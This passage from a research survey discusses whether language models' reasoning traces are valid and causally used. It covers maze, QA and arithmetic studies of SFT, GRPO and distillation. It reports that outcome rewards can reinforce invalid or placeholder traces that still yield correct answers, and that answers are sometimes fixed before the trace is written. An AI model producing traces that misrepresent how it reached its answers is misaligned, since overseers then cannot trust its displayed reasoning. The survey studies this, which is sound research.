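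The swapped models show that a model can find paths without a valid trace. These experiments did not test whether a model trained on correct traces causally uses its own trace, but one result hints that it does. On random-walk caves, the corridor model trained on correct traces solved nothing, while its swapped counterpart solved 11.7%. If both had computed the path directly from the maze, a broken search should not have made all of the first model's plans fail.

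Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in structured English. The table shows the share of correct plans.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson corridors | Depth-first corridors | Random-walk caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct trace and path | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped trace and path | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

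They read this as largely consistent with their other results, because swapped traces lifted the model far above the 1.3% that it scored on Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone did that too, so the gain cannot be credited to the traces. Compared with paths alone, swapped traces added nothing on these mazes, while correct traces added 21 points on depth-first corridors. On all three corridor types, every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces also had a valid trace. In the caves, where correct traces hurt accuracy, only 33.7% were valid. (Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have met maze problems in its earlier training.)

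Swapped traces also failed to help on iGSM. Within the training range, models scored 100% with correct traces, 87.6% with no trace and 81.7% with swapped ones. At 20 operations the scores were 83.3%, 18.0% and 16.5%, and always answering zero would score about 15%. A trace could still help when part of it was unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences, which kept the names and numbers but put them in random order. The resulting models matched the ones trained on clean traces at every length, although none of their traces passed the checker. In this task, what the trace was about mattered much more than whether all of it formed a correct derivation.

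### Adding a reward for correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the maze models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. Plan accuracy rose in both models on their own type of maze, but validity moved in different directions. In the cave model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while validity among correct plans fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor model, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and validity edged up from 97.1% to 98.2%. (The published tables disagree slightly about this model's validity before GRPO.) Multiplying accuracy by validity shows what happened to all the outputs, rounded to whole per cents:

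| Model | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, before GRPO | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Corridor, after GRPO | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Cave, before GRPO | 46% | 11% | 44% |
| Cave, after GRPO | 39% | 50% | 11% |

The cave model produced more solutions with invalid traces than before and fewer with valid ones.

An outcome reward reinforces whatever trace comes before a correct plan. Before GRPO, almost a fifth of the cave model's correct plans already had invalid traces, compared with about 3% of the corridor model's, so the reward had much more invalid search to reinforce. The mazes may matter too, because caves have many routes to the goal and a search that skips a step can still produce a legal path, while a corridor maze has only one route. The cave model's errors fit this account. Across all five test types, the share of its traces that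 first went wrong by closing a square not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%, while the share with malformed lines fell from 31% to 22%. The model may have learned to skip some of the bookkeeping because it could still produce a correct plan without it.

A further experiment on corridor mazes compared models whose training data contained different proportions of swapped traces. The results suggest that the supply of invalid traces matters even without loops.

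| Swapped traces in training | Correct plans, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among these, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The type of maze was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why validity rose in one and fell in the others. The models trained on more swapped traces had more practice finding a path without a valid search, and GRPO reinforced this. It raised the path accuracy of the corridor model trained only on swapped traces from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model still produced no valid traces.

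### Distilling traces for question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, looked for the same disconnect in pretrained models that answer questions about a text. In their traces, the model names the type of question and then quotes the facts needed to answer it, and a program can check both steps. For a question about which job someone held while working elsewhere, a correct trace gives the time relation as "during" and quotes the line about the overlapping job. For comparison, they built traces with the wrong type and irrelevant facts, followed by the right answer.

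Two small student models were fine-tuned on three datasets. CoTemp QA contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI tests simple reasoning about short stories. For students trained on correct traces, the last column gives the share of their correct traces that were followed by a wrong answer.

| Dataset and student | Accuracy, no trace | Accuracy, correct traces | Accuracy, incorrect traces | Wrong answer after a correct trace |
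|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Llama 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 42.8% |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% | 94.8% |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% | 93.1% |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 4.5% |

(Bhambri and colleagues describe the last column as shares of all samples, but that is impossible for MARCO, where Llama answered a third of the questions correctly.)

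The CoTemp QA result is a real failure of consistency, because the quoted fact usually contains the answer. The MARCO figures are harder to believe, because Llama answered 34% of questions correctly overall but apparently only about 5% when its trace was correct. Finding the right passage should not make an answer worse, so the traces or answers may have been scored incorrectly.

Students trained on incorrect traces were more accurate than those trained on correct traces in three of the six comparisons, which Bhambri and colleagues take as evidence that semantic correctness does not drive accuracy. But training on correct traces was clearly better than training on no trace in only one of the six, and comparisons where even correct traces barely help provide little evidence about what makes a trace useful. Bhambri and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between correct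 traces and correct answers, but they tested only students trained on incorrect traces, where the training data had already removed any link.

On CoTemp QA they then compared the checkable traces with traces written by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only R1 traces that led to correct answers. R1's traces produced the most accurate student in every case except Qwen3-8B, and the checkable traces produced the least accurate. The two kinds of trace differ mainly in how much of the reasoning they show, rather than in correctness. Asked which employers someone had while working for a company called TDC, R1 goes through nine other employers and compares the dates of each. The checkable trace names the relation and quotes the two matching lines, leaving out the comparisons that the student needs to learn. Style could also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written traces with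 wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on correct human-written ones, apparently because the text is closer to what the student would write.

One hundred people then rated the traces, with each of four groups of 25 seeing one kind. On a five-point scale, R1's traces scored 3.31 for helping readers understand why the model answered as it did, and the checkable traces scored 4.86. Readers rated the mental demand of following R1's traces at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the checkable traces. Summaries and explanations of R1's traces, written by another model, scored between the two on both questions. The study measured how easy each kind of trace is to follow, but it could not measure whether readers had learned anything true about how the model reached its answer, because even a clear trace may have had no effect on that answer.

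### Whether the meaning of a trace matters

The maze and question-answering studies come from the same research group at Arizona State University and are the main evidence in its position paper, which proposed the term "derivational trace". In that paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that traces resemble human working because models train on human text, and that the resemblance misleads people. They cite an experiment by the group in which showing users a trace raised their trust in both correct and incorrect answers. They want users to check answers directly, and they want developers to be free to optimise traces for accuracy even if the text becomes unreadable. On their speculative account, a trace is a learned addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more probable, and it does not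 need to mean anything to a reader.

Their conclusion is more modest than the title. They accept that a trace can have an interpretable meaning and deny only that it must have one, and the swapped models are enough to support that denial. *Beyond Semantics* goes further, stating that the gain from traces "is not connected with the expected end-user semantics". This fits the results for models trained from scratch on mazes, but not those for Qwen3-8B on depth-first corridors or the iGSM models on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, conclude that the meaning of traces does seem to matter for generalization.

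The position paper also exempts text that a model sends to an outside tool, because the tool must be able to interpret it. This exemption covers logical forms written for a solver, as in *Logic-LM*, so the paper's argument applies mainly to free-form traces that only the model itself uses.

Small models trained from scratch are good for finding counterexamples. Researchers know everything the model has seen and can check everything it writes, so one clear case is enough to refute the idea that a correct answer guarantees a valid trace. Such models cannot show how often large pretrained models reach correct answers with invalid traces. A model that has seen only mazes treats "close" as one of 944 arbitrary symbols, whereas a pretrained model has read a great deal of text in which conclusions follow from earlier steps. Qwen3-8B's perfect validity on corridor mazes suggests that this difference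 matters, although it is a single model and its traces were also in a different format.

For *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Quanta Magazine interviewed researchers on both sides of the dispute, all of whom accepted that negative findings from small, open models may not hold for the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the critical papers of summer 2025 and attributed the results of one, from Apple, to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His reply addresses whether models can solve hard problems, which Kambhampati does not dispute, but not whether their traces are valid. Outsiders have no good way to check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, the company released a rewritten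 summary of the trace, but a validator needs the original.

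## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

In the maze experiments, GRPO made both models better at finding paths, but it made only one of them more likely to write a valid search. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in three ways that could each affect the trace as well as the answer: the model trains on its own outputs rather than a teacher's, the reward scores each output as a whole, and outputs that score badly become less likely. Some other training methods share one or two of these features, so researchers can partly separate their effects.

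### One update with different weights

Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here ∇ log *p* is the change that would make token *y_t* more probable, and *A_t* is the token's advantage. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distill Where You Fail* that SFT follows the same formula, except that the teacher writes the output *y* and the advantage is 1 for every token. SFT therefore gives full and equal credit to everything the teacher wrote.

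If the three candle solutions were training examples, SFT would raise the probability of every token in all of them, including "1 − 5 = 4" and the wrong final answer of 10. GRPO with an answer reward would lower the probability of the solution that ends in 10. SFT also lowers the probability of tokens missing from its examples, since probabilities must add up to 1, but it doesn't distinguish harmless synonyms from mistakes.

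Changing who writes the output and how its tokens are weighted gives four methods:

| Method | Who writes the output | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The teacher | 1 |
| Verified self-training | The model | 1 if the output passes a check, otherwise 0 |
| GRPO | The model | The output's advantage, positive or negative |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the model does, negative if lower |

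Training the model on its own outputs addresses exposure bias, because it trains on the kind of text it will have to continue. Scoring whole outputs gives more weight to a wrong verdict, which barely changes a supervised loss averaged over many tokens but can reduce the reward from 1 to 0. However, GRPO also discourages the sound steps in a failed output.

### When checking is easier than producing

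It is not obvious why training a model with a learned reward should teach it more than training directly on the data behind that reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine this for rewards learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on it. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and sampling from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this method produces the same model as training directly on the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

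Their experiments gave a different result. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. They then applied the same loss, from the same starting point and for the same number of updates, to pairs that the model had generated and a reward model had ranked. The figure rose to 56.1%, even though the reward model had been trained on the same human comparisons used in the first run.

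Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations and found evidence against five. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can get close to people's preferences with less data than a language model needs to learn to write well. Reinforcement learning then only has to choose among the models that are best under some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible models.

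This explanation predicts that the benefit should disappear where judging is as hard as writing, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests. In the first, which used two-word summaries, training on the model's own ranked outputs raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second scored summaries by word overlap with a reference that the model could not see. A judge could predict this score only by knowing the reference, in which case it could also write the reference out. The same training changed this score from 0.354 to 0.352, whereas another pass over the original pairs raised it to 0.358. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from one small model and one kind of task, and they compare against preference training rather than SFT.

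The argument is stronger for rule-based rewards because the checker does not have to be learned. The checker also adds new information, since a program can grade a path through a maze that nobody has solved. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. Testing a proposed key to one of Patel's cryptarithms takes a few sums, while finding the key by naive search means trying billions of combinations.

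But the argument applies only to what the checker checks. Under an outcome reward, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether its traces are sound, false or missing. If checking answers is easy, reinforcement learning should be good at improving answers, but the argument gives no reason to expect better traces unless sound steps help the model reach those answers.

### Starting from corrupted examples

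If a reward can teach a model what its examples did not, the examples may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this by deliberately corrupting the training data. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, and school arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

Misra and colleagues collected wrong solutions from a trial run of GRPO and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator, leaving out a step or inventing a number. A program then inserted one of these mistakes into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. Some datasets paired a false trace with a false answer, some a false trace with the right answer, and some a correct trace with a false answer. The share of corrupted examples ranged from 10% to 100%, and with one clean dataset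 added, there were 361 SFT configurations. They then trained each resulting model with GRPO on the original, uncorrupted problems.

A problem counted as solved if at least one of two sampled answers was right. Average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every example was corrupted, but after GRPO it was about 60% at every level of corruption. After SFT, the worst configuration scored 43.57 points below the clean one, so it solved almost nothing. The largest shortfall after GRPO was 1.83 points. Across all configurations, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO.

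Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with three-line examples that showed only the layout. One example has the problem 655 + 115, a line giving the sum as 26, and the final answer 26.

| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct three-line examples | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong three-line examples | 69.30% |

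The eight-point gap between two such similar sets of eight examples suggests that individual runs vary a good deal, so it doesn't show that training on wrong sums works better than training on right ones. The best result from correct three-line examples was 69.82%, with a different number of them.

The low score without SFT is partly due to formatting. The scoring program accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker at the end of the output, and the model that went straight to GRPO wrote poorly formatted traces. When Misra and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per problem instead of two, this model solved 80.1%, and no model with a different starting point beat it by 10 points or more. So the model could solve most of the problems without SFT, but not reliably.

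Misra and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of full solutions ties the model to one style of reasoning and leaves GRPO less room to explore. They may be right, but the full solutions differ from the three-line examples in number as well as content. Training on eight full solutions would separate the effects of number and content.

The title also claims more than the experiment measured. Misra and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results do not show that GRPO made the traces accurate. A third of the corrupted configurations paired false traces with right answers, and a model that had learned this pattern could earn the full reward without correcting any steps. A model this small probably needs mostly sound arithmetic to answer GSM8K problems, so its traces may well have improved, but the cave mazes are a reason not to assume that they did.

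### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

Even eight wrong examples were much better than none, and the arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain why. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output fails, as Patel found with the cryptarithms. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight outputs, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

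so more than 92% of the groups are wasted. At a success rate of 10%, the share of groups with a success rises to 57%. A lone success does have a strong effect when it comes. Its advantage is +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The difficulty is the cost of finding one.

Researchers often design their experiments around this problem. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that their models rarely earned any reward at first, so they ran ten steps of SFT on worked solutions before starting GRPO. Groups in which every output succeeds are just as useless, and they become more common as the model improves. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) report that about 65% of groups of four outputs had identical rewards during maths training. Over time, the share of groups with only correct outputs rose faster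 than the share with no correct outputs fell.

SFT can also affect what reinforcement learning does with a weak reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with only eight problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with no answer key and a reward based on the model's own outputs. With eight maths problems, a three-billion-parameter Llama model neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a separate maths test. A Qwen model half its size, with extra mathematical pretraining, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. The Llama model had apparently memorised the answers, and it also fitted a mostly wrong answer key almost as quickly as a correct one.

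Lack of variety did not explain this, because Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's. Llama stood out in maths because its correct answers much more often followed reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues call this low "reasoning faithfulness" and conclude that faithfulness before reinforcement learning predicts whether a model will generalise. They used a language model to judge faithfulness. Their measure is closest to consistency, but it also covers whether the trace contains enough to justify the answer.

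To see whether they could change the outcome, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Training on traces raised faithfulness, slowed the rise in training reward and improved performance on new problems. This improvement was modest unless the model had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on solutions alone mostly failed, even after the extra training on mathematical text.

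This is good evidence that traces in the SFT data help, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason. The traces also taught the model to write much longer outputs, which could have helped on their own. Outside maths, faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models well. Nearly all of them scored highly on science problems, and Llama and the maths-trained Qwen scored similarly on graph problems. Rahman and colleagues found a consistent pattern only when they measured how varied the faithful outputs were. They would need to test this refinement on new models before calling it a prediction.

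Their result can be reconciled with the success of eight wrong sums. GRPO in the corruption study had thousands of problems with correct answer keys, and that much reliable feedback can make up for a poor start. A model trained on only eight problems, or with a mostly wrong answer key, depends far more on the habits it had before reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning or the checker

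GRPO combines a learning algorithm with new information from a checker, and the gains could come mainly from the checker. Comparing GRPO with verified self-training, which Patel used on the bit puzzles, is one way to find out. Both methods use the model's own outputs and check each one, but verified self-training discards the failures instead of learning from them.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared the two methods on an invented task where a program can check every step. Rules allow certain strings of letters to contract to a single letter, and the model must reduce a long string to one target letter. Many problems take too many steps to fit within the output limit, so the model has to find shortcuts. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then rewriting "bae" directly as "a" is a valid shortcut. Other shortcuts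 break the rules. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

Self-training improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems. Before this training, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after GRPO it could solve some of them within 16 attempts. Both methods produced many shortcuts. Those from self-training were mostly invalid, while GRPO increasingly produced valid ones, although neither method rewarded validity.

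The difference comes from the failures. Suppose *n* of the *G* outputs in a group succeed, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the outputs that contain it shows that GRPO's push on the feature is proportional to

$$\frac{k^{+}}{n} - \frac{k^{-}}{G-n}$$

which is the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. Take a group with four successes and four failures, and an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and three failures. The result is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Self-training sees only the one success and copies it.

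This protection depends on how often false steps cause wrong answers. By the formula, GRPO discourages an invalid step only if the step is more common among failures than among successes. In the letter task, breaking a rule tends to lead to the wrong letter. In the cave mazes and the candle problem, a false step could still lead to a right answer, so rewarding the answer provided little training signal against it.

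GRPO also depended on what the model had already learned by imitation. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining text so that contractions followed one another less often but were about as common as before, the model found far fewer valid shortcuts. They then tested Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, first using SFT to teach it to simplify them one gate at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one gate at a time, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. They did not report self-training on the circuits, so the evidence for GRPO's advantage over self-training comes from the small model.

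Self-training can still work well when the checker examines the whole output. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, used problems about rearranging stacks of blocks and an established validator that carries out each plan action by action. Qwen3-14B, reasoning at length before it answered, produced valid plans for 24 of 32 problems. Salas then trained the same model to write those 24 plans without the reasoning. On 80 new problems, the trained model produced 57 valid plans, while the original model produced 1 without reasoning and 30 with it. Eight repeats with different random seeds gave between 45 and 70 valid plans.

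Salas also tested how much the validator's choices mattered. Three training sets were drawn from the same pool of candidate plans. One used the plans that the validator accepted, another used the model's own picks, and the third used the first correctly formatted plan in a shuffled list. In the first run, training on these sets produced 102, 69 and 55 valid plans, respectively, on 160 new problems. Over eight further seeds, however, the validator's set did clearly better than the model's picks twice, clearly worse once, and showed no clear difference five times.

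The checker is still needed. The pool covered only the 24 problems for which the validator had found a valid plan, and 13 of those problems had only one candidate, so all three sets shared at least 13 valid plans. The experiment suggests that self-training can tolerate some wrong examples in a set that a checker has already filtered.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation keeps the model's own outputs but replaces the checker with a teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token given the student's text so far. In the version that Han and colleagues use, the advantage of a token is

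$$A_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token therefore gets its own score, so training can discourage a bad verdict without discouraging the sound arithmetic before it. The student can still learn from a group in which every output fails. But the formula doesn't measure truth, and the teacher's scores may be wrong for text that it would never have generated.

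How well distillation works depends on the teacher. Han and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.7% on four maths benchmarks after distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and 51.6% after GRPO. Distillation worked best on problems that the student failed in all eight attempts and the teacher solved in all eight. Training on these problems alone gave better results than training on the full dataset, though they made up less than 4% of it.

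Shi and colleagues had more success with a 4-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size. The student's average on eight maths benchmarks rose from 36.0% to 64.7%, slightly above the teacher's 64.2%, and adding GRPO to the distillation made almost no difference. The teacher had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the student learned probably came from a checker. The result therefore doesn't show that a good teacher makes a checker unnecessary.

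These maths studies scored answers, so they show little about the traces. Transcription is a better test of faithfulness because each word in the output can be checked against the page. Models that read text from images tend to replace a misspelt word with the expected one. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on ordinary pages mixed with pages in which a program had changed one letter in each of three or four words. The table shows the share of altered words that each model copied correctly in a separate benchmark.

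| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO with constant distillation | 55.5% | 41.7% |
| GRPO with distillation that fades as the student improves | 59.9% | 56.4% |

The SFT loss averages over all the tokens on a page, so a few altered words hardly affect it, even if they are decisive. The GRPO reward had a separate component for copying those words, which is consistent with GRPO's lead over SFT. The lead may therefore come as much from what the reward measured as from the use of reinforcement learning.

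Constant distillation helped one student and hurt the other. To investigate why a teacher might do harm, Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from a run that used only GRPO and assessed their outputs with a fixed teacher, which was given the correct transcription but not the image. In the altered words that the student had copied correctly, the teacher's preferred token was wrong for 9.5% of tokens at step 100 and 42.9% at step 300. Continued distillation would have pushed the student away from many words that it had learned to copy.

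The teacher had not changed. Part of the increase in teacher errors could come from harder words that the student had recently learned to copy, but probably not all of it, because teacher errors grew by almost 4,800 while correct tokens grew by about 3,200. The student's earlier text on the page had presumably also changed in ways that made the teacher less reliable. The best method in the table turns distillation off for a page once any of the student's outputs scores at least 0.95, and weakens it as the average score rises.

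### Whether imitation can generalise

In early 2025, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, compared the two methods on tasks such as combining four playing cards to make 24. After training the models, the researchers changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards different values. The SFT models did well under the original rules but often failed under new ones, while models that received reinforcement learning after some SFT did better. Lin and colleagues cite later studies reporting that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original state than SFT does and causes it to forget less of what it had learned.

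Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and argued that the training data caused it. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt told the trained model to write 1 for up and 2 for down, it kept writing "up" and "down" and scored zero. When the researchers kept the new prompt but accepted the old words, the model solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play the game but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training.

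To fix this, Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each example. In a separate change, they added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 2% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 3% |
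| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 80% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 69% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new instructions but not that of harder puzzles, where reasoning made most of the difference. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT beat reinforcement learning in every column, so the slogan does not hold as a general law. A model may memorise under SFT because it can fit its training examples that way, much as a fixed order of digits lets a model predict a verdict without making the comparison.

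The result is less convincing as evidence that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning. In the card game with five cards instead of four, however, Llama scored 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best form of SFT.

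The reasoning that the SFT models imitated also came from reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on each task with rewards, then sampled 16 solutions to every problem and kept the correct ones. Their experiment shows that SFT can pass on a skill that generalises, but not that SFT could have produced the skill without that earlier training. Because they filtered the solutions by outcome, the examples could have included correct answers reached through false steps, and SFT would have taught those steps too.

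## Intermediate steps when only the answer is rewarded

GRPO with an outcome reward has the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' filter, which checked only the answers. Every output with the right answer gets the same reward, whatever intermediate steps the model wrote.

### One group of four attempts

Suppose a model attempts the candle problem four times and answers 8 twice. The reward is 1 for an answer of 8 and 0 for anything else, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

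| Written steps | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 − 5 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 + 1 = 6 hours; 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 0 | −1 |

The attempt that ends in 6 has only one mistake, in the multiplication, but the update makes all of its tokens less likely. The correct subtraction "5 − 1 = 4" begins one successful attempt and one failed attempt, so the increase and decrease in its likelihood cancel. The false subtraction "1 − 5 = 4" appears only in a successful attempt, so training on this group makes the model more likely to write it.

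Over thousands of groups, accidents like this average out, and what remains is whether a step really improves the chance of a right answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make this precise. In their simplified setting, a model picks one operation from a fixed menu at each step, and a verifier checks only the final output. They prove that the direction of the expected update depends on a ratio:

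$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model picks this operation})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model picks another one})}$$

Training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct operation has a clear advantage at every step, training finds the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. If a false step leads to the right answer as often as the true one, as in the cave mazes, training does not favor the true one.

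The ratio also depends on how well the model handles the rest of the problem. Suppose a weak model gets the right answer 40% of the time when it guesses, but only 30% of the time when it starts a calculation correctly, because it usually makes a mistake later. The ratio for the correct start is 0.75, so training teaches the model to guess, even though the calculation would work every time once the model had mastered it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can cause this failure even on very simple problems. Their proofs cover only training on successes, so they are a better guide to the mechanism than to what GRPO will do to a particular language model.

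*FaithRL* (2026) measured step accuracy during training by having a language model compare each sentence of a trace with a reference solution. At the start, 51.4% of the steps passed. GRPO with an outcome reward did not meaningfully improve this rate, whereas a method that also rewarded the steps raised it to 82.5%.

### Traces the model does not use

Yu and colleagues tested how an outcome reward affects the other properties of a trace. They used 40 types of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a library of programs that generate questions and score answers. They left out puzzles that the starting model almost always or never solved, then ran GRPO on 20,000 examples of each type. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model.

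They tracked two scores. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), the truncation score defined earlier, is the average change in the probability the model assigns to its answer when its trace is cut short. It needs no judge. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover an answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise.

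SR therefore relies on a learned judge. A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97), although two models from one company may make the same mistakes. SR also doesn't measure whether the steps are true. The candle trace with "1 − 5 = 4" would probably pass, since anyone who accepts its first step can complete the calculation.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzle types and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 types, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the trace. On a puzzle about rearranging a matrix, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a restatement of the instructions. On Futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's whole trace became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

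To test whether the model needed its traces, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same puzzles but made it answer immediately. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately was about five points more accurate on average. Where either score had ended high, the model that wrote a trace was 18 points more accurate. A model trained with an outcome reward can evidently learn to solve some puzzles without learning to reason in writing.

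Written reasoning could still be useful on those puzzles. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzle types on which both scores had ended near zero. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the answers. The table gives approximate scores at the end of GRPO.

| Expert traces before GRPO | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
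| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. So written steps could help on these puzzles, but GRPO did not find useful ones from its original starting point. Barzilai and colleagues describe this failure for weak starting models, although the expert traces may also have taught the model how to solve the puzzles.

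Yu and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without expert traces by adding either CIR or SR to the outcome reward. When using CIR as a reward, they cut each trace at only ten points to save computation. Adding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement remained when they removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring.

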